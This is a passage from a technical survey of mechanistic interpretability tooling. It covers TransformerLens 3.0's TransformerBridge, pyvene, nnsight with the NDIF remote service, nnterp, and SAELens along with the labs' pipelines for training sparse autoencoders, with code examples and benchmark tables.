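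He also reported that the first beta covered about 90% of the ways people used the library. It could in principle load almost 5,000 models, compared with 200 in TransformerLens 2. The work took much longer than the two months first planned, although that plan was only for reaching a beta.

Meyer then stepped back, and Jonah Larson became lead maintainer in February 2026. Larson is a software engineer who had worked with Meyer on earlier projects and had contributed to TransformerLens since the autumn of 2025. The library has had at least three people in charge since 2022, and the two most recent came from software engineering rather than interpretability research. That background suits the work, much of which is keeping up with other people's model code. Hundreds of other projects used the library's code, but it had few people to rely on when a maintainer needed to leave.

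### TransformerBridge

Version 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that TransformerBridge keeps HuggingFace's own implementation of a model and attaches hook points to it. An architecture adapter maps each standard part, such as a layer's attention or MLP, to the corresponding part of the HuggingFace model. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, an adapter's developer also supplies the model's settings and any rules for rearranging its weights. People can distribute adapters in separate packages, much as in Meyer's plugin proposal.

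Clément Dumas took a similar approach in nnterp, a public library built on another library, nnsight. Dumas writes in *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* that nnterp preserves HuggingFace's implementations and gives their parts common names.

Larson said the new version covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. There are far more models than architectures because many models share an architecture, including the fine-tuned copies that users publish. Besides ordinary transformers, the architectures include LLaVA, which accepts images, and Mamba, which processes text without attention.

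Most existing experiments need few changes. To run the earlier patching code on the bridge, a researcher replaces the import and the loading command:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
```

The second command restores the old weight processing. Without it, the bridge leaves HuggingFace's weights unchanged. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, this is the biggest change in behaviour, because analyses that depend on processed weights can give different numbers after an upgrade. `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks` work as before, and the old hook names are still available alongside new ones. HookedTransformer also still works, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version. Older notebooks and course materials will then need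 either an update or an older version of the library.

The bridge keeps HuggingFace's code, so it can't start a run partway through the model from a residual stream that the researcher supplies, as HookedTransformer can. Starting partway saves computation in activation patching, because nothing before the patched layer changes. In the 12-layer John and Mary experiment, starting each run at the patched layer would avoid about 46% of the layer computations. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, the bridge can't do this because HuggingFace's code controls the sequence of layers, and forcing it to skip some would be fragile or could corrupt the model's state.

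### What later versions added

At release, the bridge had no built-in way to spread a model over several GPUs. HookedTransformer had one, though the developers still called it experimental in February 2025. The bridge also lacked options to change the context length or load only a model's first few layers. Larson described the bridge's support for Mamba and for models that combine attention with other mechanisms as a rough proof of concept.

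The option to use several GPUs returned within about two months. By June 2026, researchers could set the number of GPUs the bridge used or a memory limit for each. They could also change the context length, load a compressed model they had already prepared, and choose an earlier training checkpoint. They still could not load only the first few layers.

The bridge splits a model using HuggingFace's method, which normally places whole layers on different GPUs under one process, so a hook on any layer receives the complete activation. But the GPUs mostly run one at a time, so adding more increases memory, not speed. For heavy use of large models, *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for the inference engine vLLM, is faster but less flexible.

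### Writing adapters with Claude

In his April announcement, Larson planned a tool that would have Anthropic's Claude draft an adapter from the name of a HuggingFace architecture, and he hoped to automate the job eventually. By about September 2026, the library covered more than 140 architecture families and 15,000 models, according to the README of its repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*. One large update that summer added dozens of adapters and listed Claude Fable 5 as a co-author.

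The developers compared many of the new adapters' outputs with those of the original HuggingFace models, and most of the reported comparisons matched exactly. The work also exposed errors in the bridge. Some components had stayed in training mode, so a model with dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, could give different results for the same prompt. With Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the bridge's logits differed from HuggingFace's by as much as 13.6.

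The ERNIE error arose in the bridge's own attention code, which rotated the model's position information in the wrong pattern. The bridge uses this code instead of HuggingFace's for many models so that researchers can hook the values inside the attention calculation. For architectures with more unusual attention, the developers let HuggingFace's code do the whole calculation, which keeps the output faithful but can leave fewer places to attach hooks. TransformerBridge has greatly reduced the problem of imperfect copies but not eliminated it.

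By July 2026, the developers had also verified only 1,109 of the 15,585 supported models in the project's registry, or about 7%, with its full checks. The rest get some indirect testing, because models that share an architecture usually run the same code. But testing one model can miss problems in another with the same architecture. A tiny version of Arcee's Trinity model with random weights passed its tests, but folding layer norm in the real 6-billion-parameter model changed its computation and raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.34 to 10.87. The developers then turned folding off for that architecture.

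They ran these checks on ordinary processors at 32-bit precision, which limited them to models of up to about 10 billion parameters. For families that come only in larger sizes, such as Llama 4 and MiniMax-M2, they had verified only miniature versions. Researchers can look up whether a model has passed before loading it. For the largest open models, they would still need to compare the bridge's output with HuggingFace's themselves, on hardware that many university groups don't have.

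## pyvene, nnsight and NDIF: separating the experiment from the model

With PyTorch hooks or TransformerLens, an experiment runs in the same process as the model, so a researcher who wants to study Llama 3.1 405B must first get that model running. Three projects separate the experiment from the model. pyvene, from Stanford, stores interventions as a configuration that people can share. nnsight, from Northeastern University, captures an experiment so that another computer can run it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), also from Northeastern, is a free service that runs these captured experiments on its computers.

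### pyvene: interventions as a configuration

Earlier libraries mostly expressed interventions as code. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, introduced a library in which the researcher lists them instead. Each entry gives a layer, a part of that layer and a type of intervention, such as replacing an activation, adding to it or just collecting it. The library then attaches the necessary hooks. This code, adapted from the paper, prepares an intervention on GPT-2:

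```python
import pyvene as pv

_, tokenizer, gpt2 = pv.create_gpt2()
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
    "intervention_type": pv.LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention,
    "low_rank_dimension": 1,
    "component": "block_output",
    "layer": 8,
})
model = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)
```

A `save` command writes the configuration to disk and can upload it to HuggingFace's public site, where other researchers can download it. In the paper's examples, the researcher supplies the prompts and token positions separately when running the model, so anyone repeating the work also needs the short script that contains them.

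A configuration can combine several interventions. In one example with GPT-2, the main prompt is "The capital of Spain is". At layer 3, pyvene copies in the activation at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the activation at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is". "Italian" then appears among the five most likely next tokens, as if the prompt had been "The language of Italy is". Wu and colleagues also reproduced the main result of a well-known study of where GPT-2 XL stores facts in about 20 lines of code.

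### Searching for the direction that holds a variable

Ordinary patching copies a whole activation, including information that has nothing to do with the question. The intervention in the code above copies only part of it and learns from examples which part to copy. The method is called distributed alignment search (DAS). In its simplest form, it looks for one direction $r$, a vector of length 1. If $h_b$ is the activation from the main prompt and $h_s$ the activation from the source prompt, the patched activation is:

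$$h' = h_b + \left(r \cdot h_s - r \cdot h_b\right) r$$

This replaces the amount of $r$ in $h_b$ with the amount in $h_s$ and leaves the rest of $h_b$ unchanged. Suppose the main prompt is "The capital of Spain is" and the source prompt is "The capital of Italy is". If $r$ holds the information about which capital to name, the patched model should answer "Rome". Training adjusts $r$ to make "Rome" more likely, while GPT-2's weights stay fixed. The same method can find a larger subspace by learning several directions at once.

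Wu and colleagues tried the method on Pythia-6.9B, an open-weight model with 6.9 billion parameters. They used prompts of the form "John walked because", with 47 typically male names and 10 typically female ones. The model always predicted the expected pronoun, "he" or "she", as the next word. At every layer and token position, they trained a one-dimensional intervention to switch the pronoun. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the gender from the activation.

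The probe reached 100% accuracy almost everywhere, while the interventions worked in far fewer places. The name's gender was therefore readable at many points where changing it made little difference to the pronoun. A researcher who relied on the probe alone would have overestimated how much of the model was involved in choosing the pronoun. Trained interventions also need checking, because training chooses a direction for its effect on the output and may find one that forces the right pronoun even though the model normally relies on something else.

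pyvene still needs a computer that can run the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that its support for complex interventions made it less efficient, and they left work on several GPUs or machines for later. One later use of the library takes a different route to large models. Stanford NLP's *NDIF Integration* explains that pyvene can wrap a model loaded through nnsight, so a pyvene configuration could in principle run on NDIF's hardware, although the page describes the remote part as under construction.

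### nnsight: writing the experiment before the model runs

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, designed their two systems together, after a survey of 184 papers suggested that researchers were mostly studying models well behind the best available ones. nnsight wraps any PyTorch model and exposes the inputs and outputs of all its parts. The researcher writes the experiment inside a Python `with` block called a tracing context. Their main example changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B:

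```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
mlp = lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()

last = out["logits"][:, -1].argmax()
print(lm.tokenizer.decode(last))
```

The input to the matrix `down_proj` is the list of an MLP's 14,336 neuron activations, which the matrix turns into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The first line inside the block sets three of these activations to 10 at the last token, and the model's next word changes from "truth" to "lie". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use the example to show how short the code is. It takes three lines, compared with six using ordinary PyTorch hooks. One prompt is little evidence that these neurons generally reverse the meaning of a sentence.

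In the design that the paper describes, the lines inside the block do not act on real activations. This is deferred execution, and it works as follows:

1. `mlp.input` returns a placeholder for a value that does not exist yet.
2. Assigning 10 to part of the placeholder records an operation.
3. `lm.output.save()` records that the researcher wants to keep the model's output. nnsight deletes other values as soon as no remaining operation needs them.
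4. When the block ends, nnsight attaches hooks to the parts of the model that the code mentioned and runs the model. Each hook carries out the recorded operations that belong to its part.
5. nnsight removes the hooks and puts the saved output in `out`.

### Getters, setters and the no-cycle rule

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call the recorded operations an intervention graph. They begin with the model's own computation, which they treat as a graph of values $V$ and operations $A$. Each value is the result of one operation and can feed into others. An edit by the researcher adds a second, smaller graph with values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of links connect the graphs:

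$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The links in $\mathcal{G}$ are getters, which carry a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations. The links in $\mathcal{S}$ are setters, which carry a result back to one of the model's operations. In the "truth" example, a getter takes the neuron activations to the operation that overwrites three of them, and a setter takes the altered list to `down_proj`. Another getter takes the model's output to the operation that saves it.

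The combined graph must not contain a cycle. If an edit reads a value $v$ and writes to an operation $a$, the model must have no path from $a$ to $v$. A researcher can copy an activation from layer 5 to layer 20, because the model computes layer 5 first. Copying from layer 20 to layer 5 in the same run would create a cycle, because changing layer 5 would change the layer 20 activation being copied. The researcher has to run the model twice, first to get the layer 20 activation and then to insert it at layer 5.

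Activation patching between two prompts can take a single run. In another example from the paper, Llama 3.1 8B processes "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of" side by side. One line of code copies layer 5's output from the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre", and the model's answer to the second prompt changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

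Because the graph is data and not a running program, researchers can store it as a text file, track its versions or send it to another computer. nnsight can also test the graph with fake tensors, which have a shape but no contents. This catches errors, such as adding two vectors of different lengths, before the researcher uses a large model.

### Current versions run ordinary Python

nnsight no longer works quite as the paper describes. According to NDIF's *nnsight*, the package page for version 0.6.2, the library captures the code inside the block and runs it in a separate thread, a part of a program that can wait while other parts continue. When the code asks for a layer's output, the thread pauses until the model has computed it. The code then receives the real activation, changes it if the researcher wants, and continues to the next request. Google DeepMind's team built a similar mechanism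 with greenlets.

The thread design makes experiments easier to write. In the graph design, a condition such as "if this neuron is above 5, set it to zero" needed special treatment because the neuron's value did not yet exist when Python ran the line. With threads, an ordinary `if` statement can use the value.

The researcher has to write requests in the order in which the model runs. Code that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 raises an error, because the model has already passed layer 2 by the time the code tries to read it. The graph design's no-cycle rule was less strict and allowed those two reads in either order, since neither depended on the other.

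The page for version 0.8.4 of NDIF's *nnsight*, dated 23 November 2026, keeps this approach and much of the older code style. It also covers diffusion models, which generate images, and a version of nnsight for the inference engine vLLM. NDIF provides instruction files for coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which may otherwise rely on outdated examples.

### nnterp: the same names for every model

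nnsight works on a developer's own implementation of a model, so it avoids the imperfect copies that troubled TransformerLens. But it also keeps each developer's names for the parts. With nnterp, the wrapper that Dumas wrote for nnsight, a researcher can write `model.layers_output[5]` for GPT-2, Llama or Gemma. As Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, explains, the library holds a table of renaming rules for each architecture, and the original names still work. It covered more than 50 model variants when the paper came out. Users can add a missing model by supplying its names.

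HuggingFace implementations also differ in what a layer returns. Some return the activations directly, while others return them as the first item in a tuple. In version 4.54 of HuggingFace's transformers library, Llama and Qwen layers switched from tuples to plain activations. Existing code often used `[0]` to select the first item in the tuple, but after the change `[0]` selected the first prompt in the batch. If the code then used `[:, -1]` to select the last token, it got the last number of every token's vector instead. PyTorch raised no error because the indexing was still valid, and Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

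nnterp caught the change on the first day because it runs tests whenever a researcher loads a model. The tests check that activations have the expected shapes, that interventions change the output and that skipping a layer has effects only where it should. If the researcher has asked for attention patterns, nnterp also checks that each token's attention adds up to 1. Dumas describes these as sanity checks, not guarantees.

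Attention patterns remain the most fragile part. To reach them, nnterp looks for a particular variable inside HuggingFace's attention code, so a new release that renames the variable can break access. The model also has to use a slower attention implementation that produces the whole pattern.

### NDIF's funding and hardware

In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to build NDIF. Northeastern computer scientist David Bau leads the project, according to the university's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024). NSF is committing the money in stages, starting with $1.6 million and reaching about $6.2 million by October 2025, according to *National Deep Inference Fabric for Large AI Systems*, an entry in HigherGov's commercial database of government awards.

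The NDIF team develops the software at Northeastern and uses computing power from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. University supercomputers normally lend whole machines to one researcher at a time. The researcher has to load a model first, even though an interpretability experiment may need it for less than a second. NDIF keeps models loaded and lets researchers take turns using them.

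### A request from laptop to GPUs and back

Adding `remote=True` to the tracing context, as in the "truth" example, sends the experiment to NDIF. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the route it took in the published design:

1. On the laptop, nnsight loads a "meta" version of the model, which contains the names and shapes of its parts but no weights. The researcher can therefore write an experiment on Llama 3.1 405B without downloading 810 GB.
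2. nnsight converts the intervention graph to text and sends it to NDIF's web server.
3. The server puts the request in a queue and directs it to the right model.
4. A large model runs on many GPUs, with a slice of the weights, called a shard, on each. The first shard receives the request and passes it to the others. They all wait until they have the complete graph, then run the model together.
5. When the graph needs an activation that is split across GPUs, NDIF gathers the pieces into a full activation, carries out the researcher's operations on it and splits the result again.
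6. The first shard collects the values the researcher asked to save and places them in storage. NDIF notifies the laptop, which downloads them.

Because of the fifth step, a researcher who wants to change neuron 30,000 can write 30,000, and NDIF keeps track of which GPU holds it. Garçon's article left this part out. Gathering activations takes temporary memory and communication between GPUs, so an experiment that touches every layer needs more of both than one that touches a single layer.

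As with Garçon, researchers can reduce their data before it leaves the server, for example by saving one logit difference instead of a whole layer's activations. They can also group several runs into a session, which is sent as one request. The John and Mary experiment could send all 180 patched runs this way. Researchers can also use a session to train small networks on the server. One of the paper's examples trains a linear probe on activations from Llama 3.1 405B and sends back only the finished probe.

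### Who can use NDIF, and which models it hosts

NDIF is free but requires an API key, a personal code that identifies the user to the service. Its pages differ on who is eligible. *Get Started* says that all the hosted models are open for public use, while *The Fabric* says that the NSF-funded computers are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Remote Execution*, part of the documentation for lmprobe, another library that connects to NDIF, also warns that access is limited to users based in the US. Researchers with neither a US affiliation nor a US collaborator are therefore probably ineligible.

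Such a researcher can still use nnsight on any hardware, and a university can set up its own version of the service because NDIF has published the server code. nnsight downloads the meta version of a model from HuggingFace, so users who lack the developer's permission to download that model there cannot send requests to it on NDIF.

In April 2026, NDIF's front page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, featured Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J 6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also listed smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1 models. Researchers can ask the service to load others, including checkpoints saved partway through training. The selection changes, and a status page shows which models are currently available.

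The largest featured model, Llama 3.1 405B, came out in July 2024, so it is not recent. Its age matters a lot for questions about the latest reasoning models, but may not matter much for questions about how size affects a model's internals. People who don't write code can run some experiments through Workbench, NDIF's web application.

### How fast local and remote experiments run

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first compared nnsight with other libraries on a single machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. Besides pyvene and TransformerLens, they included baukit, a small set of tools that Bau had released in 2022. Each library patched activations in a batch of 32 sentences of the John and Mary type. The times are in seconds:

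| Library | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Gemma 7B | Patching Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

For the two larger models, the libraries took nearly the same time, so a researcher with a suitable GPU can choose between them for other reasons. TransformerLens was slower to load models, probably because it converted their weights to its own format. It also took nearly three times as long to patch GPT-2 XL, an exception the paper does not discuss. These tests predate TransformerBridge, so the loading times may be closer now.

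The second test compared nnsight on that machine with nnsight on NDIF. It used OPT, a family of open-weight models from Meta. These times, also in seconds, are for a selection of the models:

| OPT model | Local setup | Local patching | NDIF setup | NDIF patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
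| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution saves time for models of 3 billion parameters or more, though the total time for setup and patching was already lower on NDIF at 1.3 billion. The saving comes entirely from not having to load the model. Patching itself was slower on NDIF at every size, because the request and the results had to travel over a network.

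Whether NDIF is faster therefore depends on how many batches the researcher runs. With the 66-billion-parameter model, a local user loses about 23 seconds at the start and then gains 0.85 seconds on each batch, so the local machine catches up after about 27 batches. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 70B, the same calculation gives about 114 batches. Sessions, which send many runs together, should delay that point. This comparison assumes that the researcher has the four H100s. For someone who doesn't, NDIF makes the experiment possible, and a second or two of delay matters little.

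Waiting for other users could cause longer delays, because the published version of NDIF ran requests to the same model one after another. The team simulated between 1 and 100 users sending requests to Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU. The typical response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. Each simulated request only read one layer's output for a prompt of up to 24 tokens. Real users may send much longer jobs, which would hold up everyone behind them. The team planned to combine several users' requests in one run of the model.

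### NDIF and Petals

The third comparison was with Petals, a public system in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a large model's layers. Petals can send a layer's activations to the researcher, who edits them and sends them back. The researcher's code never leaves their computer, which makes the system easy to share, but the activations cross the network twice for each edit. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens each, the residual stream at one layer of Llama 3 8B is about 4 MB each way.

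Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of NDIF and Petals on one GPU, over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. The two performed similarly when they only ran the model. For activation patching, NDIF was significantly faster because it made the edit on the server and returned only the final measurement. The result supports moving the experiment to the model. It is weaker evidence about Petals in general, since its developers built it mainly for ordinary use of large models and the test did not use a network of volunteers.

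### Sharing among colleagues and among strangers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name Garçon and Petals as the systems most similar to theirs. They argue that because Garçon runs arbitrary code, users cannot safely share a copy of the model, and giving each user a separate copy is very expensive. Garçon does run arbitrary code, but Elhage and colleagues contradict the conclusion, writing that several users may share a server.

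Whether such sharing is safe depends on who the users are. Among colleagues, the main danger is an accident. One researcher's function might use up the GPUs' memory, or change a weight without restoring it, and spoil other people's runs. That is annoying, but the team can find the cause and restart the server.

A public service also has to expect deliberate attacks. A stranger who could run any Python code might read other users' experiments, copy their API keys or use the GPUs for something else. The intervention graph was a good answer to this problem because it consisted of recorded operations on a model's values rather than arbitrary code. NDIF also gave users copies of the model's parameters, so no one could change the model for the next person. Its advantage over Garçon was that strangers could share a model, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described it more broadly as the ability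 to share a model at all.

The move to ordinary Python weakens that argument. If NDIF now receives captured code instead of a graph, it needs another safeguard, such as a sandbox that isolates the code from the rest of the machine. A sandbox can work well, but safety then depends on how carefully engineers built it rather than on the format of the request.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also encourage companies to offer this kind of access to closed models, and they consider it technically feasible without revealing the weights. A company would have to restrict which activations outsiders could read, or how many, to stop them from calculating the weights, and some experiments would become impossible. Many parts of a transformer multiply an input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to give an output $y = Wx$, so a user who can read both $x$ and $y$ for enough different tokens can solve for $W$.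 For the `down_proj` matrix in the "truth" example, 14,336 suitably varied tokens would be enough in principle, or roughly the length of a long article. NDIF doesn't need these restrictions because it hosts models whose weights researchers can already download.

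## SAELens and the labs' pipelines for training sparse autoencoders

Training an SAE takes activations from hundreds of millions or billions of tokens, while a patching experiment on NDIF may occupy a large model for less than a second, so the two need different software. Engineers have to collect the activations, shuffle them, train the SAE, evaluate it and, if they want others to use it, publish it. Anthropic's 2024 blog post *The Engineering Challenges of Scaling Interpretability* describes some of the difficulties, and Google DeepMind's papers on Gemma Scope give more detail. Researchers elsewhere can use SAELens, a public library for training and loading SAEs, or one of several smaller libraries.

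### Why activations need shuffling

A model processes text in order, so it produces the activations for neighbouring tokens one after another. These activations resemble each other because the tokens usually share a topic, a language and a style. An SAE learns in small steps, each based on a batch of a few thousand activations. If a whole batch came from two articles, the step would adjust the features to suit those articles, and the next step would adjust them to suit others. The SAELens documentation warns that such correlated activations can hurt training, so SAELens shuffles them. Anthropic also shuffles its activations, according to a training recipe in its Transformer Circuits Thread.

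It is less clear how thorough the shuffling has to be. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* describes tests on a one-layer model. The author normally shuffled 524,288 tokens at a time and expected much worse results without this step, but in a small test, three unshuffled runs seemed to do better. Shuffling probably matters more for large models, because an activation in a deep model depends less on its own token and more on the surrounding text than it does in a one-layer model. Big batches also reduce the problem, since a batch of 131,072 tokens made up of 64-token passages already mixes 2,048 passages.

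Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind shuffled activations in groups of about a million, each enough for 244 batches. They guessed that a perfect shuffle would not have improved the SAEs much, but they did not check this systematically.

### Shuffling 100 TB

Anthropic chose to shuffle far more data together. According to OwnYourAI.com's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the blog post, Anthropic had 100 TB of activations, much more than a machine can hold in memory. Its first method produced the shuffled data one chunk at a time and read the entire dataset for every chunk, which became a bottleneck lasting several days.

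The method slows down as the dataset grows because there are more chunks and each one takes longer to produce. If the dataset has size $D$ and a machine can shuffle an amount $M$ in memory, the machines read $D^2/M$ in total. If $M$ is 100 GB, a 100 TB dataset has 1,000 chunks, and the machines read 100,000 TB. This would take a cluster that reads 100 GB per second more than 11 days.

Anthropic replaced this with a shuffle in several passes. The following example shuffles nine activations from three texts, A, B and C, on machines that can each hold three.

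1. Each machine reads one text and sends each activation to a pile chosen at random:

| Machine | Reads | To pile 1 | To pile 2 | To pile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A1, A2, A3 | A3 | A1 | A2 |
| Second | B1, B2, B3 | B1 | B3 | B2 |
| Third | C1, C2, C3 | C2 | C1 | C3 |

2. Each machine reads one pile and shuffles it in memory. Pile 1 might come out as C2, A3, B1.
3. The machines join the piles end to end.

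The piles may be uneven with so few activations, but with billions they come out nearly equal. The machines read each activation twice, which makes 18 reads, compared with 27 for the first method. The saving is much greater at full size. For 100 TB, the machines read 200 TB instead of 100,000 TB, though they also have to write everything twice. The same cluster would finish reading in 33 minutes.

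If a machine can't write to 1,000 piles at once, it can make fewer, larger piles and split each again in another pass. If each pass splits a pile into up to $k$ smaller ones, $p$ passes can shuffle a dataset of size $M k^{p-1}$, where $M$ is the machine's memory. With 100 GB of memory and 100 piles, two passes can handle 10 TB and three can handle 1,000 TB.

### Splitting an SAE across GPUs

The SAE itself can also be too large for one GPU. *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among the company's researchers, reports that SAEs for small models ran on a single GPU, but those for commercial models needed several, so the team had to work out how to distribute the parameters.

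An SAE has one encoder vector and one decoder vector per feature, each as long as the activation. Gemma 2 2B's activations are 2,304 numbers long, and Google DeepMind trained SAEs with 1,048,576 features on them. Each SAE has about 4.8 billion weights, more than Gemma 2 2B itself. The weights take up 19 GB at 32-bit precision. Adam, the usual training algorithm, also needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to 77 GB.

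One way to use several GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU holds the whole SAE and trains on different activations, and after each step the GPUs add up their gradients for all the weights. With tensor parallelism, each GPU instead holds some of the features. Every GPU receives the full activation $x$, computes the strengths of its own features and adds up their contributions to the reconstruction. If GPU $g$ holds the set of features $S_g$, the full reconstruction is:

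$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{g}\left(\sum_{i \in S_g} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i\right)$$

The GPUs need to exchange only the sums in brackets, one vector per activation. For $F$ features and a batch of $B$ activations, data parallelism exchanges about $2F/B$ times as many numbers. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096, so the ratio is 512 for an SAE with 1,048,576 features and 8 for one with 16,384.

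Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It used tensor parallelism for all of them except those with 16,384 features, which trained so fast that copying activations onto the chips took longer than the training step. For these it used data parallelism, so that each chip received only its own share of the activations. Eight older chips (TPUv3) took 45 milliseconds to train a 131,072-feature SAE on one batch, and about a day to train it on 8 billion tokens.

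Some types of SAE are easier to split across GPUs than others. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ strongest features for each activation, so the GPUs have to exchange values to find them. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own learned threshold and stays at zero below it, so each GPU can apply its features' thresholds without data from the others.

### Feeding many training runs

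Researchers don't know in advance how sparse an SAE should be, so they usually train several at the same point in the model. For Gemma 2 9B, each training run needs more than 1 GB of activations per second, and separate runs would each read the same terabytes from disk.

Lieberum and colleagues put servers between the disks and the training runs. Each server reads one part of the data for a given layer and point, keeps some batches in memory and sends them to runs on request, continually replacing the oldest batches with new ones. Wide SAEs train more slowly than narrow ones, and some runs crash, so each run records which batches it has used. If a run falls behind, the servers go through the data again and supply what it missed. The runs may therefore see different data in a different order, which makes them slightly harder to compare, but the team considered the gain in speed well worth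 it.

Google DeepMind says it used Mishax to collect activations from Gemma 3 for Gemma Scope 2, the December 2025 successor to Gemma Scope. The company's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the work required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first release.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) kept the same shuffling and the same way of splitting single-layer SAEs. Models that cover several layers, such as the cross-layer transcoders used for circuit tracing, needed new engineering. A feature in such a model can write to many layers, and the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. The team spread the decoder weights over many chips and used code that skips inactive features. They also started from single-layer SAEs they had already trained, leaving out later-layer features that closely matched ones chosen from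 earlier layers.

An outside researcher can build a small version of such a pipeline on rented hardware. *Training a Sparse Autoencoder in Less Than 30 Minutes* describes one that keeps activations in Amazon's S3 storage service. Several processes download them into shared memory, and the training process reads them from there.

### SAELens

Joseph Bloom started SAELens, and its citation entry also names Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. An early package page, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, lists "Make Research like Play" among its aims, which is similar to Nanda's aim for TransformerLens. The two libraries briefly overlapped in 2024, when TransformerLens gained a class for inserting SAEs into a model. Meyer removed the class just before version 2.0 and directed users to SAELens, which now provides it. TransformerLens developers could then concentrate on running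 models, while SAELens developers kept up with the fast-changing methods for training SAEs.

By default, SAELens generates activations during training and shuffles them in a buffer, as He et al. did for Llama Scope. After each refill, it shuffles the whole buffer, sends half to the SAE and keeps the rest, so activations from neighbouring tokens usually end up in different batches. At 32-bit precision, a buffer of 100,000 activations from Gemma 2 2B takes up less than 1 GB, while saving its activations from 4 billion tokens would take about 37 TB.

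The buffer mixes activations only from texts the model has processed recently, so the order of the source texts still matters. A researcher who wants to try many settings can save the activations first, though this takes disk space. SAELens's training code accepts activations from any source, including image models and classifiers.

SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* says beginners can usually train a decent SAE for a real language model in a few hours on one A100 GPU. It recommends at least 2 billion tokens, and ideally 4 billion, for JumpReLU SAEs with the default settings. Processing 2 billion tokens in a day requires about 23,000 tokens per second, which is much easier with a small language model than with a large one. The guide also warns that SAEs often train badly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that would save memory, and its developers don't know why.

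SAELens also has a common format for loading SAEs. This code, adapted from SAELens' front page, loads one from Gemma Scope:

```python
import sae_lens

sae = sae_lens.SAE.from_pretrained(
    sae_id="layer_12/width_16k/canonical",
    release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",
)
features = sae.encode(activations)
rebuilt = sae.decode(features)
```

An SAE's input activations can come from TransformerLens, nnsight or an ordinary PyTorch hook. Other training libraries may store SAE weights differently, so users can write a loader that converts them to the SAELens format. SAELens saves an SAE's training settings with its weights, so another researcher can start from those settings.

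SAELens sometimes changes an SAE when saving it. During training, a BatchTopK SAE keeps the strongest features across a whole batch, so whether a feature is active on one text depends on the other texts. SAELens saves it as a JumpReLU SAE with fixed thresholds, so the result for a text no longer depends on the rest of the batch. Google DeepMind made a similar adjustment before publishing Gemma Scope. It had trained the SAEs on rescaled activations, so it built the scaling into the finished weights to let users supply ordinary activations.

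### Other libraries and the limits of one GPU

The library dictionary_learning reads activations through nnsight. *SAE for VLM*, which studies models that process images and text, is one project that uses it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has a simpler library with few options, which mainly trains TopK SAEs on HuggingFace models. It never saves activations to disk, which avoids the storage problem but makes trying new settings slower. OpenMOSS, the group behind Llama Scope, also published its training code.

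SAELens added the Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE design in October 2025 and changed it five days later to match the version in another library, dictionary_learning. Users can also add their own SAE designs without rewriting the rest of the training code.

The projects differ considerably in scale:

| Project | Language model | Most features in one SAE |
|---|---|---|
| *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, with SAELens | Gemma 2 2B | about 32,000 |
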